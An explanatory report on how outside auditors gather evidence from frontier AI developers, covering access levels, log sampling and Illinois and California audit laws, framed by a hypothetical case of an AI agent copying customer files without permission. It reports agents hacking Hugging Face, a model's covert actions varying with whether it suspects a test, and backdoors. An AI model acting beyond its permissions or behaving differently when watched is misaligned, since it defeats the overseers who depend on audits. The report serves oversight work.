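# Evidence collection and procedural rights in independent audits of frontier AI developers

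## What is an independent audit of an AI developer, and what gives the auditor authority?

In an independent audit of an AI developer, an outside party with access to non-public information checks whether the company keeps its safety and security commitments or obeys the rules that apply to it. The auditor then states a conclusion that people outside the company can rely on. This report covers frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models (each law sets its own threshold). The practice is young. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* in September 2026 that no standard yet exists for a rigorous audit, and the people who design audit procedures borrow from older fields such as financial auditing, aviation safety and arms control.

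Many of the hard questions arise in one hypothetical case, the log dispute. A developer runs AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision, for business customers. One agent copies files from a customer's network without permission to open them. An auditor already under contract to check the developer's safety commitments asks for the agent logs from the 90 days before the incident, which record every instruction the agents received, every tool they used, and every output. The developer's lawyers object that the logs contain customer data and would reveal trade secrets, namely the internal instructions and tooling that make the agents work. The developer's systems automatically delete logs after 120 days, so the oldest entries the auditor requested will start to disappear a month after the incident.

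Both sides have a point. Without the earlier logs, the auditor cannot tell whether the agent had tried the same thing before, and the developer promised its customers confidentiality.

### What counts as an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal with more than forty authors from auditing organisations, universities and policy institutes, is the fullest attempt to define the terms. It uses "verification" for confirming that a particular claim is true, and "evaluation" for measuring the properties of a model, a system or a company. An audit can include both, but it also requires a qualified party to work systematically from evidence, examine the organisation's records and activities as well as its technology, and give assurance that the company's claims are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. The auditor is the outside person or organisation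 that does this work and is responsible for the conclusion. Where specialists contribute, a lead auditor takes responsibility for the whole audit.

In the log dispute, running the agent again in a test environment to see whether it steals files would be a model evaluation. The result could be correct but misleading, because the developer might run an internal variant of the agent with wider permissions than the public product, or loosen a filter the week after the test. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for mistaking a finding about one part of a company for a finding about the whole. They therefore want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. This wider scope probably also explains why audits meet objections that evaluations mostly avoid. An auditor needs logs, minutes and interviews, while an evaluator who sends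 prompts to a model through an interface needs hardly any of the company's papers.

Everyday usage is looser. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (October 2026) treats evaluators and auditors as one profession. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Under the stricter definition, they would count as auditors only if their work ended in a conclusion about the company's claims or compliance.

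Many companies also have an internal audit team that reviews other teams and has some independence from the people who build the products. Such a team has an advantage in the log dispute because it could probably stop the deletion the same afternoon without asking anyone outside the company. But its members are paid by the company whose release dates depend on their findings. Brundage and colleagues describe the pressure on safety staff to narrow their scope or sign off early, and consider internal audit alone not independent enough for credible assurance.

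Government inspection meets that threshold, and the inspectors act under public law, but Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors for most of the work. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to keep up with changes in the models. They also think it unwise to concentrate power over AI oversight in one institution. In their scheme, governments set minimum requirements, accredit or supervise the auditors, and punish negligent audits. This arrangement resembles financial auditing. Its drawback is that private auditors don't start with the legal powers an official can have, and hold only those that a contract or a law grants them.

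### Why public documents are not enough

Developers already publish a good deal, especially in system cards, the reports that describe a new model's properties and risks. Brundage and colleagues agree that outsiders can do useful work with public material and that companies should release more of it. But they object that it rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, whether the result holds outside the test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding. For example, a public statement about the hypothetical incident might truthfully report that an agent took files and that engineers fixed the fault, but leave out ten earlier attempts.

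They also expect the gap to widen. Developers may use some dangerous systems only internally, where no outsider can test them. Companies also have a legitimate reason to withhold details about risks and safeguards that would help criminals and hostile states. As systems grow more complex, observers can learn less from the final output about how the system produced it.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, afterwards described the access that a thorough independent investigation would need, hardly any of which could be provided through a public website. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff,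 and search the training data for similar episodes.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents is as helpless as one with none. He thinks auditors primarily need access to people.

### Where the authority comes from

An auditor's authority over an AI developer comes from the developer's consent, from a statute that requires the developer to open its records, or from state powers that officials use themselves or delegate to an auditor. An audit can rest on more than one of these.

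An auditor's authority today usually rests on the developer's consent. The two sign a contract, normally confidential and written for that audit, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The investigation that followed the Hugging Face hack shows what consent can achieve. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises and opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing that mattered to the investigators' conclusions. That statement is valuable, but readers have to take the investigators' word for it.

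If the developer in the log dispute refuses, an auditor who relies on consent cannot take the logs. If the contract grants access to them, the auditor can invoke its dispute clause or, in principle, sue. Otherwise, the auditor can negotiate, report a scope limitation (a restriction that kept the audit from evidence it needed), or resign. The auditor is therefore in a much stronger position if the developer agreed before the incident to hand over its logs. Brundage and colleagues recommend contracts that specify in advance what auditors may examine and require disputes to go quickly to an independent mediator. If a company refuses without adequate justification, they think auditors should draw an adverse inference (count the refusal against the company).

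An auditor's commercial interest in being invited back can weaken its authority. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to being careful because they want the companies to let them back in. An auditor with that worry may never ask for evidence such as 90 days of logs.

A statute removes some of this dependence. From January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year and grant access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. In July 2026 DLA Piper (2026) called it the only AI law in the United States with a third-party audit requirement; California has since adopted standards and a registry for auditors. Under a law like the Illinois Act, the auditor in the log dispute can cite the developer's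 duty to grant access, argue that the logs are reasonably necessary, and record a refusal in the report. But the auditor cannot force the developer to hand over the logs. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties under the Illinois Act, so a determined developer can keep refusing until the Attorney General acts.

State power gives an auditor the most authority. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf and can fine a provider that denies access. In other fields, such as competition law, inspectors may enter premises and copy records, sometimes under a court warrant. An auditor with such powers can respond to a refusal with a fine, a court order or, where the law allows it, continued collection of evidence. However, the official decision or warrant limits what the auditor may look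 for, and the company gains rights of defence that it would not have against a private contractor.

### Five stages of handling evidence

An objection is a reason given by the developer, or by anyone else the evidence affects, for not preserving, copying, reading, relying on or publishing an item. These are separate stages, but the developer in the log dispute has treated them as one, as if a good reason not to publish the logs were also a good reason to let them expire.

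- **Preserve.** The developer switches off automatic deletion for the 90 days in question. The logs stay on its own servers and no outsider sees a line of them. The trade-secret objection has almost no force here. The customer-data objection has a little, because the developer may have promised its customers to delete their data on time.
- **Copy.** Someone makes a duplicate, which could stay sealed on the premises or go to a neutral custodian. A second copy is a second thing to steal, so security becomes a fair ground for objecting, particularly if the copy leaves the building.
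- **Read.** The auditor opens the logs. Both of the developer's objections now apply in full, though there are partial answers: the developer might mask customers' names, or the auditor might read on a company machine under a confidentiality agreement.
- **Rely on.** The auditor uses the logs as a basis for a conclusion. Secrecy matters less at this point than accuracy. The developer might argue that the auditor misread an entry, or that the agent in question was a test version.
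- **Publish.** The auditor quotes or describes the logs in a report. Trade secrets are most exposed here, and redaction, the removal of information before others see the document, usually meets the objection without touching the earlier stages.

The argument for separating the preservation of evidence from the auditor's access to it is that deleting a log and revealing a trade secret are both irreversible. Preserving the logs at once while a neutral person decides whether the auditor may read them avoids both kinds of loss, and requires only some storage and a short delay in deletion. The two stages are harder to separate when the evidence is a person's memory or the behaviour of a running system, because there may be nothing to preserve until somebody has asked the question or run the test.

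Existing texts already make some of these distinctions. The Illinois Act lets the auditor read unredacted material but allows the developer to restrict note-taking, copying and removal. The developer's right to redact applies when it publishes. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors in draft findings and respond to preliminary conclusions, which are objections to reliance. They treat disputes over access separately. Neither text requires disputed records to be preserved unchanged while the parties argue, which is the first thing the auditor needs in the log dispute.

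### How much confidence an audit can give

Two auditors can both reach a favourable conclusion after very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. At the lower levels, the auditor can catch mistakes but is less likely to catch fraud. The auditor takes less on trust at each higher level, and at AAL-4 the method should be reliable even if the company uses every opportunity to cheat.

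| Level | Typical length | Basis of the conclusion | What the auditor can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, plus company statements taken largely at face value | Any intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Mostly direct evidence, including samples of logs and staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment | About $1 million or more |
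| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks, tamper-evident logs, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

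Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to the costs. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year, given investment in protocols that protect intellectual property. They judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible, but thought that with significant early investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. They want every frontier system to get at least an AAL-1 audit, and the developers of the most advanced systems to move up to AAL-2 soon. They concede that an AAL-1 engagement would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields.

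How an auditor would handle the log dispute depends on the assurance level. An AAL-1 auditor might accept a signed account of the incident and never see the logs. An AAL-2 auditor would probably sample the logs and could miss the relevant night. At AAL-3, the developer would have agreed beforehand that the auditor may examine anything, so it would have little basis for objecting to the auditor reading the logs at all. An AAL-4 auditor could also check whether anyone had altered the logs before handing them over.

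The levels remain a proposal. The Illinois General Assembly asked for audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but named no level, so the required depth of an audit is open to dispute. The higher levels require more authority than an ordinary contract gives the auditor. For AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the developer to pay the auditor. For AAL-4, they expect that governments will probably have to take part to lend legitimacy, enforce access and let the auditors see national security information.

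## What evidence does an auditor need, and how is it gathered?

Even if the developer in the log dispute hands over the logs, the auditor still has to decide how far to trust them and what else to ask for. That might include the minutes of the meeting that approved the agent's release, interviews with the engineers who set its permissions, or a chance to run the agent again. Each of these can be informative on some questions and misleading on others. Financial auditors have long-established rules for weighing such evidence. Auditors of an AI developer's safety commitments don't have to follow these rules, but most of them suit that work too.

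### Enough evidence, and good enough

International Standard on Auditing 500 (ISA 500) requires an auditor to obtain "sufficient appropriate audit evidence" to support an opinion, as worded in the Irish edition, IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 500 (Updated October 2023)* (2023). The American counterpart, the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, uses the same test and defines both terms. Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence. An auditor needs more when the risk of a serious error is higher and less when the evidence is better. Appropriateness is the quality of the evidence, meaning its relevance to the claim and its reliability. Collecting more weak evidence doesn't make up for its weakness, so if one manager says the agents are safe, nine others repeating it add little.

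Relevance is easy to misjudge. ICPAK's *Audit Evidence*, a Kenyan audit manual, gives the example that proof that goods exist in a warehouse does not show what they are worth. Likewise, a careful test showing that the agent no longer steals files is reliable evidence of its current behavior, but it does not show what the agent did in the previous 90 days, which is what the auditor in the log dispute wants to know.

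The PCAOB generally considers evidence more reliable if it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company, if the auditor obtains it directly, and if it is an original rather than a copy. The company's own records are more reliable if it has effective controls over them. CPA Ireland, an accountancy body, adds in its summary of ISA 500 that documents are more reliable than spoken statements. Unsupported statements by the company's staff rank near the bottom, and under the PCAOB's standard AS 1105 they are never enough on their own to show that a control works.

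This ranking is awkward for AI audits because almost all the evidence comes from the developer. In the log dispute, however, the customer whose files the agent copied probably has its own network records, which would rank above the developer's logs. The auditor should get them directly from the customer, because someone could alter them if they came through the developer. American financial auditors must check for such alterations for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, according to WICPA's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025).

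The IAASB, the international board that writes ISA 500, is also revising it. The board is taking comments on a draft, *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 500 (Revised)* (2026), until 15 December 2026, and aims to finish in the last quarter of 2027, according to its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026). An AI audit contract that incorporates ISA 500 should therefore say which version applies.

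### Company records

Governance records include the company's safety framework, board minutes and the log of who approved each release. They can prove that someone in authority knew about a risk on a certain date and went ahead anyway. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) suggest tests for such documents that an outside auditor could also use. The auditor checks whether the safety framework has ever stopped or changed a release, and reads unredacted minutes to see whether the company released a model while a recorded safety concern was unresolved.

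These records are limited because they mostly describe how a company intends to work. Gomez and colleagues cite audits of the Boeing 737 MAX that found staff systematically failing to follow documented procedures. Minutes can also mislead, because the people who write them know who may read them, and managers may have made the real decision earlier in a chat channel. It is therefore better to request the records behind a particular decision than a type of document. For a release, the auditor might request everything the approvers had in front of them, including drafts, dissenting comments and the messages in which they agreed.

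Technical logs record events more directly and can show which tool an agent used, when, and with what permissions. Training records can similarly show how the model was developed. Gomez and colleagues propose that auditors trace a worrying output back through the data records to its source and search the history of the training code for undocumented changes. Training datasets are usually too large and too sensitive to hand over, but controlled querying could let an auditor search them without taking a copy. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes controlled querying among the fullest kinds of disclosure.

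A log contains only what engineers configured the system to record. Gomez and colleagues illustrate this with an invented audit finding in which the incident logs lacked the surrounding conversation and routine deletion had removed important data before anyone investigated. An accurate log entry can also be ambiguous. For example, a line showing that an agent copied a customer's file doesn't show whether the customer had agreed to it. An auditor who requests logs should therefore also request the settings that determine what the system records, how long it keeps the entries and who can edit them.

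A financial auditor who relies on any information from the company must check whether it is accurate and complete. The PCAOB requires this, as does the UK edition of ISA 500 published by the FRC, the British audit regulator. Completeness is usually harder to check than accuracy, because the auditor can compare an entry with another source but will find it harder to notice a missing one.

### Who chooses the sample

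An auditor can't read every line that thousands of agents produce in 90 days. Under the PCAOB's AS 1105, the auditor can examine all the records, pick specific ones, or take a sample. Software can make it realistic to examine everything, for instance by scanning every session for access to a forbidden network. Picking specific records, such as the sessions that set off an alarm, is the best way to find a suspected event. But the PCAOB warns that auditors cannot project results from hand-picked items onto the rest. The auditor needs a random sample to estimate how common breaches are.

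Suppose 2% of agent sessions contain a breach of the developer's rules. Each session drawn at random has a 98% chance of being clean, so the chance that 150 sessions are all clean is 0.98^150, or about 5%. The chance of finding at least one breach is

1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 95%.

An auditor who finds nothing in 150 sessions can therefore be fairly confident that the breach rate is below 2%, but can't conclude that it is zero. If one session in a thousand contains a breach, a sample of 150 has only about a 14% chance of including one, and the auditor would need about 3,000 sessions for a 95% chance. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every breach. If the auditor recognises only 70% of them, the chance of detecting at least one in 150 sessions at a 2% breach rate falls from 95% to about 88%.

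The figure depends even more on who defines the set the auditor samples from. Suppose the developer has 10,000 sessions and 200 contain a breach, which is again 2%. All 200 come from an internal variant of the agent that accounts for 2,000 sessions. The developer exports the other 8,000 and labels them "production logs". The auditor draws 150 of these at random and finds no breach. The report might still claim a 95% chance of detection, but the real chance was zero for a sample of any size. This could happen without anyone lying, because the engineer who made the export may have thought that "production" excluded internal use.

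If the developer picks the 150 sessions as well, they show only that it has 150 clean sessions.

The auditor's request should therefore define the set, for example as every session of every variant of the agent between two dates. It also helps to ask for a count from a separate system, such as billing or computing usage, and compare it with the number of sessions in the export. The auditor should draw the random numbers only after the developer has fixed the list. Statistical and cryptographic checks can then make later omissions or changes harder to hide.

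### Interviews and observation

Staff can explain what documents leave out, such as why someone muted an alarm or whose approval counts in practice. The PCAOB allows anything from formal written questions to informal conversation, provided the auditor evaluates the answers. AS 1105 doesn't describe in detail how to conduct interviews, though the low rank of spoken evidence suggests an approach.

The auditor should choose the interviewees, using the logs and the organisation chart, and include the junior engineer who was on call as well as the manager the company offers. Interviewing people separately makes it harder for them to adjust their accounts to each other. The auditor should begin with an open question about a particular occasion, such as what happened the last time a model failed a safety test, because people can answer a general question by reciting the policy. The auditor should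 show the relevant documents only after hearing the answer, and ask about any differences between the two. Finally, the auditor should ask what record would confirm each important statement and request it.

The auditor should write up notes of the interview the same day, let the interviewee correct them, and keep both versions. If a company lawyer attends, the auditor should record that in the notes, since an engineer may speak less freely with a lawyer present.

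Even honest interviewees forget things, and many know only their own part of the system. Two interviewees may also give matching accounts because they heard the same office rumour. When one source contradicts another, AS 1105 requires the auditor to do the work needed to resolve the contradiction and to consider how it affects the rest of the audit. If an engineer remembers reporting an earlier theft but the incident register has no entry for it, the auditor would have to check whether the register is complete as well as whether the engineer remembers correctly.

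On-site observation can show whether a control works in practice. For instance, the auditor could ask an engineer to try to copy a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, without getting the second person's approval that company policy requires. If the system blocks the copy, that is better evidence than a policy document. But the PCAOB notes that an observation covers only the moment when it takes place and that people may work differently when watched. The auditor should therefore be able to choose the time and the user account, preferably at short notice.

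### Access to the model

Models can also behave differently under observation, and an auditor's ability to detect this depends on their level of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three main levels. With black-box access, the auditor sends prompts and reads the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access covers everything, including the weights, the activations (values the model computes while producing an answer) and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further).

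Black-box queries can prove that a model can do something dangerous, and a single working cyberattack may be enough. They are much weaker evidence that it can't, because there are far too many possible prompts to try. Even with a single prompt, if a harmful answer appears once in 10,000 attempts, the auditor needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Charnock and colleagues argue that access to the model's word probabilities gives more accurate estimates from fewer samples. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

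Ordinary queries also test the model and its filters together. To test the model separately, the auditor can request a version without safety training or filters. If this version can plan an attack that the public version refuses to discuss, only the safeguards prevent the public version from helping. This result can mislead if the auditor presents it as the risk from the public product, so the auditor should run the same tests on both versions.

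Auditors' own tests rank high because auditors obtain the results directly, whether they repeat the developer's tests or use new ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include frontier AI developers, writes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that repeating a test can reveal programming errors in the original, scores that change when the prompt is slightly reworded, or unnoticed bias in the scoring. It recommends concentrating on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. But repeating a badly designed test only confirms its result. A microbiology quiz, for example, may be a poor measure of the ability to make a weapon, which is a reason to let auditors set their own criteria, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

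These tests are also not fully independent, because the developer supplies the model. The auditor may be testing a different version from the one customers will use. Charnock and colleagues note that a model can change significantly in the 20 working days before its release. The auditor should ask for the exact version identifier and later check it against the released model.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written with Brundage's organisation AVERI, focuses on a more recent problem, evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell a test from real use and change its behaviour accordingly. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI on experiments in which they edited the reasoning that OpenAI's o3 model writes before it acts. The model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%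 when they removed passages in which it considered that it might be in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages.

The experiments involved one model, and the editing may have disturbed its behaviour in other ways. But both results support the same conclusion, and a tester with only query access could not have obtained them.

Reading a model's reasoning isn't always enough to detect evaluation awareness. Apollo Research also reports Anthropic's analysis of its model Mythos Preview, in which the rate of evaluation awareness was 0.8% in the written reasoning and 6.5% for awareness visible only in the activations. The second figure depends on Anthropic's uncertain interpretation of internal signals, but if it is roughly right, an auditor who read every transcript would miss most cases.

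White-box access shows an auditor what is inside the model, but not how the company trained it or what its staff found in earlier tests. Casper and colleagues call access to that information "outside-the-box" and treat it as a separate need.

### How much access is enough

Charnock and colleagues combine access to the model, information about it and time into three levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
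|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including versions without safety training; the model's reasoning; filters on or off | Main topics in the training data, system prompt, statements about internal test results, details of safeguards | At least 20 working days | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, word probabilities and filter responses | AL1 plus tool settings and detailed test methods | At least 20 working days | Large jumps in capability |
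| AL3 | AL2 plus activations and direct access to filters | AL2 plus a breakdown of the training data, full test reports and transcripts | More than 20 working days | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the result |

They think AL2 is clearly within developers' reach. They based the levels on public information about current practice and expect to revise them. One kind of access can't simply replace another. An auditor who has the full training data but can only query the model would struggle to find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers. Auditors also need enough time to review the evidence, since a thousand pages of test reports are of little use to someone with three days to read them.

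Apollo Research wants more than AL2. It proposes that evaluators get access to activations by default whenever there is reason to suspect evaluation awareness. It also proposes that outside evaluators get the equivalent of any access a company's internal testers used, unless the company can show that the evaluators don't need it or that an alternative works as well.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum would match the depth of an assessment to its purpose and provide "only the minimum information necessary", while protecting training data and weights. In their view, checking a developer's reasoning may require only documents, whereas independent testing usually needs more hands-on access. Models far from a dangerous threshold may need only a targeted check.

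This is sensible up to a point, and Charnock and colleagues also match access to risk. The disagreement is mostly about who decides and who has to give reasons. The Forum's approach lets the developer judge what access is necessary, while parity requires it to justify giving outsiders less access than its own staff had. Both organisations have an interest in the answer, since the Forum represents companies that would face the scrutiny and deeper access makes Apollo Research's work easier. The Forum's report also excludes auditing and regulatory compliance from its scope, so using it to limit an audit goes beyond its purpose.

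Parity seems the better starting point for audits. The Forum's rule is partly circular, because the auditor may need deep access to find out whether the model is far from a threshold. Parity also depends on a fact the auditor can ask about, namely what access the internal team used. But it would not be enough if the internal team had tested too little, so it should be a minimum.

Security is the best reason for caution about how much access auditors get. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that word probabilities can help someone reconstruct parts of a model's design and that white-box access carries the greatest risk of theft. As a compromise, Casper and colleagues suggest letting the auditor run any analysis on the model but not copy its weights. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, would involve public bodies directly in grey-box and white-box tests and leave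 most governance audits and black-box tests to private firms under public oversight.

### Writing the request

A request for "all materials relating to the incident" is hard to comply with or contest because nobody knows exactly what it covers. Gomez and colleagues' sample audit plan is more specific. For a review of incident response, it lists policies, procedures, incident logs, interviews and the technical means of containing an incident. But it is a yearly plan and doesn't specify which days' logs the auditor needs or who must produce them. A formal request should identify the item, period, custodian (the person who holds the evidence), purpose, form and deadline.

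In the log dispute, it might look like this:

| Element | Request | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Item | All sessions of every agent variant, with instructions, tool use and outputs, plus the logging settings | The developer can object to one part and supply the rest |
| Period | The 90 days before the incident, with exact start and end times | Both sides can check whether days are missing |
| Custodian | The named head of the team that runs the log storage | One person is responsible for the search and can explain any gaps |
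| Purpose | To establish whether an agent had taken files without permission before, and whether staff knew | The developer can propose a less intrusive source that answers the same question |
| Form | The original format, readable on a company machine, with each customer's name replaced by a consistent code | The auditor can follow one customer through the logs without learning its name |
| Deadline | Deletion stopped within 24 hours; written objections within five working days; access within ten | The logs survive the argument, and the auditor can record a missed date |

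The deadline has three parts because preserving the logs and reading them are separate stages. The written purpose also helps under the Illinois Act because it explains why the logs are reasonably necessary.

Stating the purpose of a request can reveal what the auditor suspects. The auditor should therefore describe the question but not disclose which sessions it will examine until the developer has fixed the full list of sessions. Requests for model access should be equally precise. "Access to the agent's model" could mean a public chat window, so the auditor should specify the version, the level of access, the safeguards to switch off, the number of queries and the dates. If the first batch of logs suggests that another system is relevant, the auditor can send a second request with its own purpose and deadline.

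## What access do current laws give auditors?

Whether a developer has to comply with such a request depends largely on where it does business. In the United States, only Illinois gives private auditors of frontier developers a statutory claim to evidence. California regulates these auditors but gives them no right to evidence. In the European Union, the European Commission can demand evidence from AI developers, but an auditor working for the developer can't. A different European law gives auditors of large online platforms the strongest claim to evidence. None of these laws explains how an auditor and a company should settle disputes over access.

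### Illinois

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes the state's audit requirement as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The audit requirement applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first meets these conditions, whichever is later.

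The auditor's access to "all materials reasonably necessary" depends on what the auditor has to check. The audit covers only one section of the Act, which requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, summarize the risks from internal use for the state, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours is in another section, so the audit doesn't directly cover it.

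The Act is about catastrophic risk, which the Illinois General Assembly defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident in the log dispute, an agent copying one customer's files, falls far short of that. The auditor therefore can't demand the logs just because the incident was alarming, and needs to connect them to a commitment in the developer's framework. If the framework commits the company to monitoring its agents for unauthorised access, the logs are probably the best evidence of whether it did so. If the framework doesn't mention monitoring, the developer can reasonably argue that the auditor doesn't need them.

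A developer can therefore influence what its auditor may see by how it words its framework. The framework has to address certain topics, including how the company responds to critical safety incidents and how it manages models that get around oversight during internal use, but the company decides how specific to be. An auditor who wants the logs should quote the relevant commitment when stating the request's purpose.

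Another weakness is the word "materials". It clearly includes documents and records, and the auditor must receive unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. But it may not include interviews, visits to the engineers' offices or a chance to run the agent again. The auditor could argue that it includes these because the report must assess the company's internal controls in detail. That assessment covers whether senior staff have real authority over the controls, which is difficult to judge from documents alone. Still, the Act doesn't plainly forbid a developer from handing over the documents and declining the interviews. An audit contract should therefore list access to staff and models separately from documents.

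The developer may impose "security protocols" on the auditor to protect its trade secrets and confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. The Act's examples are limits on taking notes and on copying, keeping or removing materials, a requirement to read materials on the developer's premises, and confidentiality terms. The list is open-ended, so a developer could add other protocols.

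All of these examples restrict how the auditor handles the evidence, but none lets the developer withhold it. On the most natural reading, the developer in the log dispute could make the auditor read the logs in a locked room but could not refuse access because they contain trade secrets. In practice, though, a ban on notes could make the logs almost useless, because an auditor who needs to check 3,000 agent sessions can't do so from memory. The auditor would then have to argue that a restriction that prevents the audit is a denial of access, and no court has yet had to decide whether it is.

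The developer's other objection, that the logs contain customer data, has less support in the Act. The Act doesn't list customer confidentiality as a ground for security protocols, although the listed grounds of public safety and cybersecurity might cover some of the same material. But the Act leaves duties under other laws in place, so the developer could still rely on a privacy statute. A promise in a customer contract is a weaker basis, because the developer could have written an exception for audits into it.

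Illinois law sets stricter conditions on redactions than on security protocols. A developer may redact a published document only where necessary, and must describe and justify the redaction as far as the concern behind it permits. A developer that bans note-taking under its security protocols doesn't have to give the auditor any reasons, even though the ban affects the whole audit.

The signed Act names no one to decide whether materials are reasonably necessary or whether a security protocol goes too far, and it sets no deadline for producing evidence. The auditor has no right to sue. The Attorney General can seek penalties if a developer fails to have the required audit, but denying access is not on the list of punishable violations. To penalize a denial of access, the state would presumably have to argue that an audit without the necessary evidence doesn't meet the Act's audit requirement.

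The auditor can at least describe the problem in the report, which must explain the method and the nature of the information reviewed. Nothing expressly requires the report to list what the developer withheld. A careful auditor would list it anyway, because a reader told only that the auditor reviewed "incident documentation" won't know whether that included the logs.

The retention rules protect the report much better than the evidence behind it. The developer must keep the full report while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterwards. It must also keep the text it redacted from published documents for five years. But the Act doesn't require it to keep agent logs, so it can delete them after 120 days without breaching these rules. The auditor has no duty to keep working papers, and the developer may forbid the auditor from keeping them.

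State officials may also see less than the auditor did. The developer sends them a redacted report, and if they ask for access, they again get a redacted version. The Act exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers in the state's possession from public-records requests, which suggests lawmakers expected officials to obtain some of them, but it doesn't give officials a specific procedure for obtaining them.

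### California

California has begun by regulating auditors, but the two laws Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 do not require developers to hire an auditor or give one access to anything.

Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly rules out any requirement to engage one as a condition of developing or operating an AI system in the state. Developers have a modest incentive to do so, because a court hearing a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system can treat an audit that followed a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

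Access could still improve indirectly. The agency must consider existing audit standards when it sets the criteria for designation, and it must develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation over problems such as poor documentation. It could require designated auditors to turn down work when a developer refuses them essential evidence. A developer that wanted a recognised audit would then have a reason to provide that evidence. The effect would depend on the agency's choices and on how much developers value the designation.

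The second law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer or carry out a "covered AI audit", which checks the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors can't examine their own work for the developer or negotiate for a job there during the audit. An auditing firm also can't assign anyone who, as an employee of the developer in the previous 12 months, had significant responsibility for the subject of the audit.

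AB 1405 is more useful than the Illinois Act when evidence is missing. The auditor's report must disclose "any material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access available" and any matters within its scope that the auditor did not assess. In the log dispute, a registered auditor would have to disclose the missing logs if they were material to the audit. Licensed accountants can instead follow their own professional standards for the report, as long as it addresses the required subjects.

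However, the auditor gives the report to the developer, and AB 1405 doesn't require either of them to publish it. The disclosure may therefore reach only the company that withheld the logs. It would be more useful if a contract or another law required publication.

Registered auditors must also keep the information they gave the developer, and the documentation needed to support their results, for at least ten years. This could conflict with the terms of an Illinois audit if one audit serves both states and the developer forbids the auditor to keep materials. AB 1405 has an exception for audits required by statutes that take effect earlier, but its wording leaves unclear whether that might cover Illinois audits. The auditor's contract should specify who will hold the documents for those ten years, especially because a copying ban also makes it harder to prove later what the auditor saw.

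Under AB 1405, before removing an auditor from the registry, the agency must give the auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. The agency can also obtain information while investigating a complaint about an auditor. The law has no comparable procedure for an auditor whose client refuses to hand over evidence.

### California's executive order and the November recommendations

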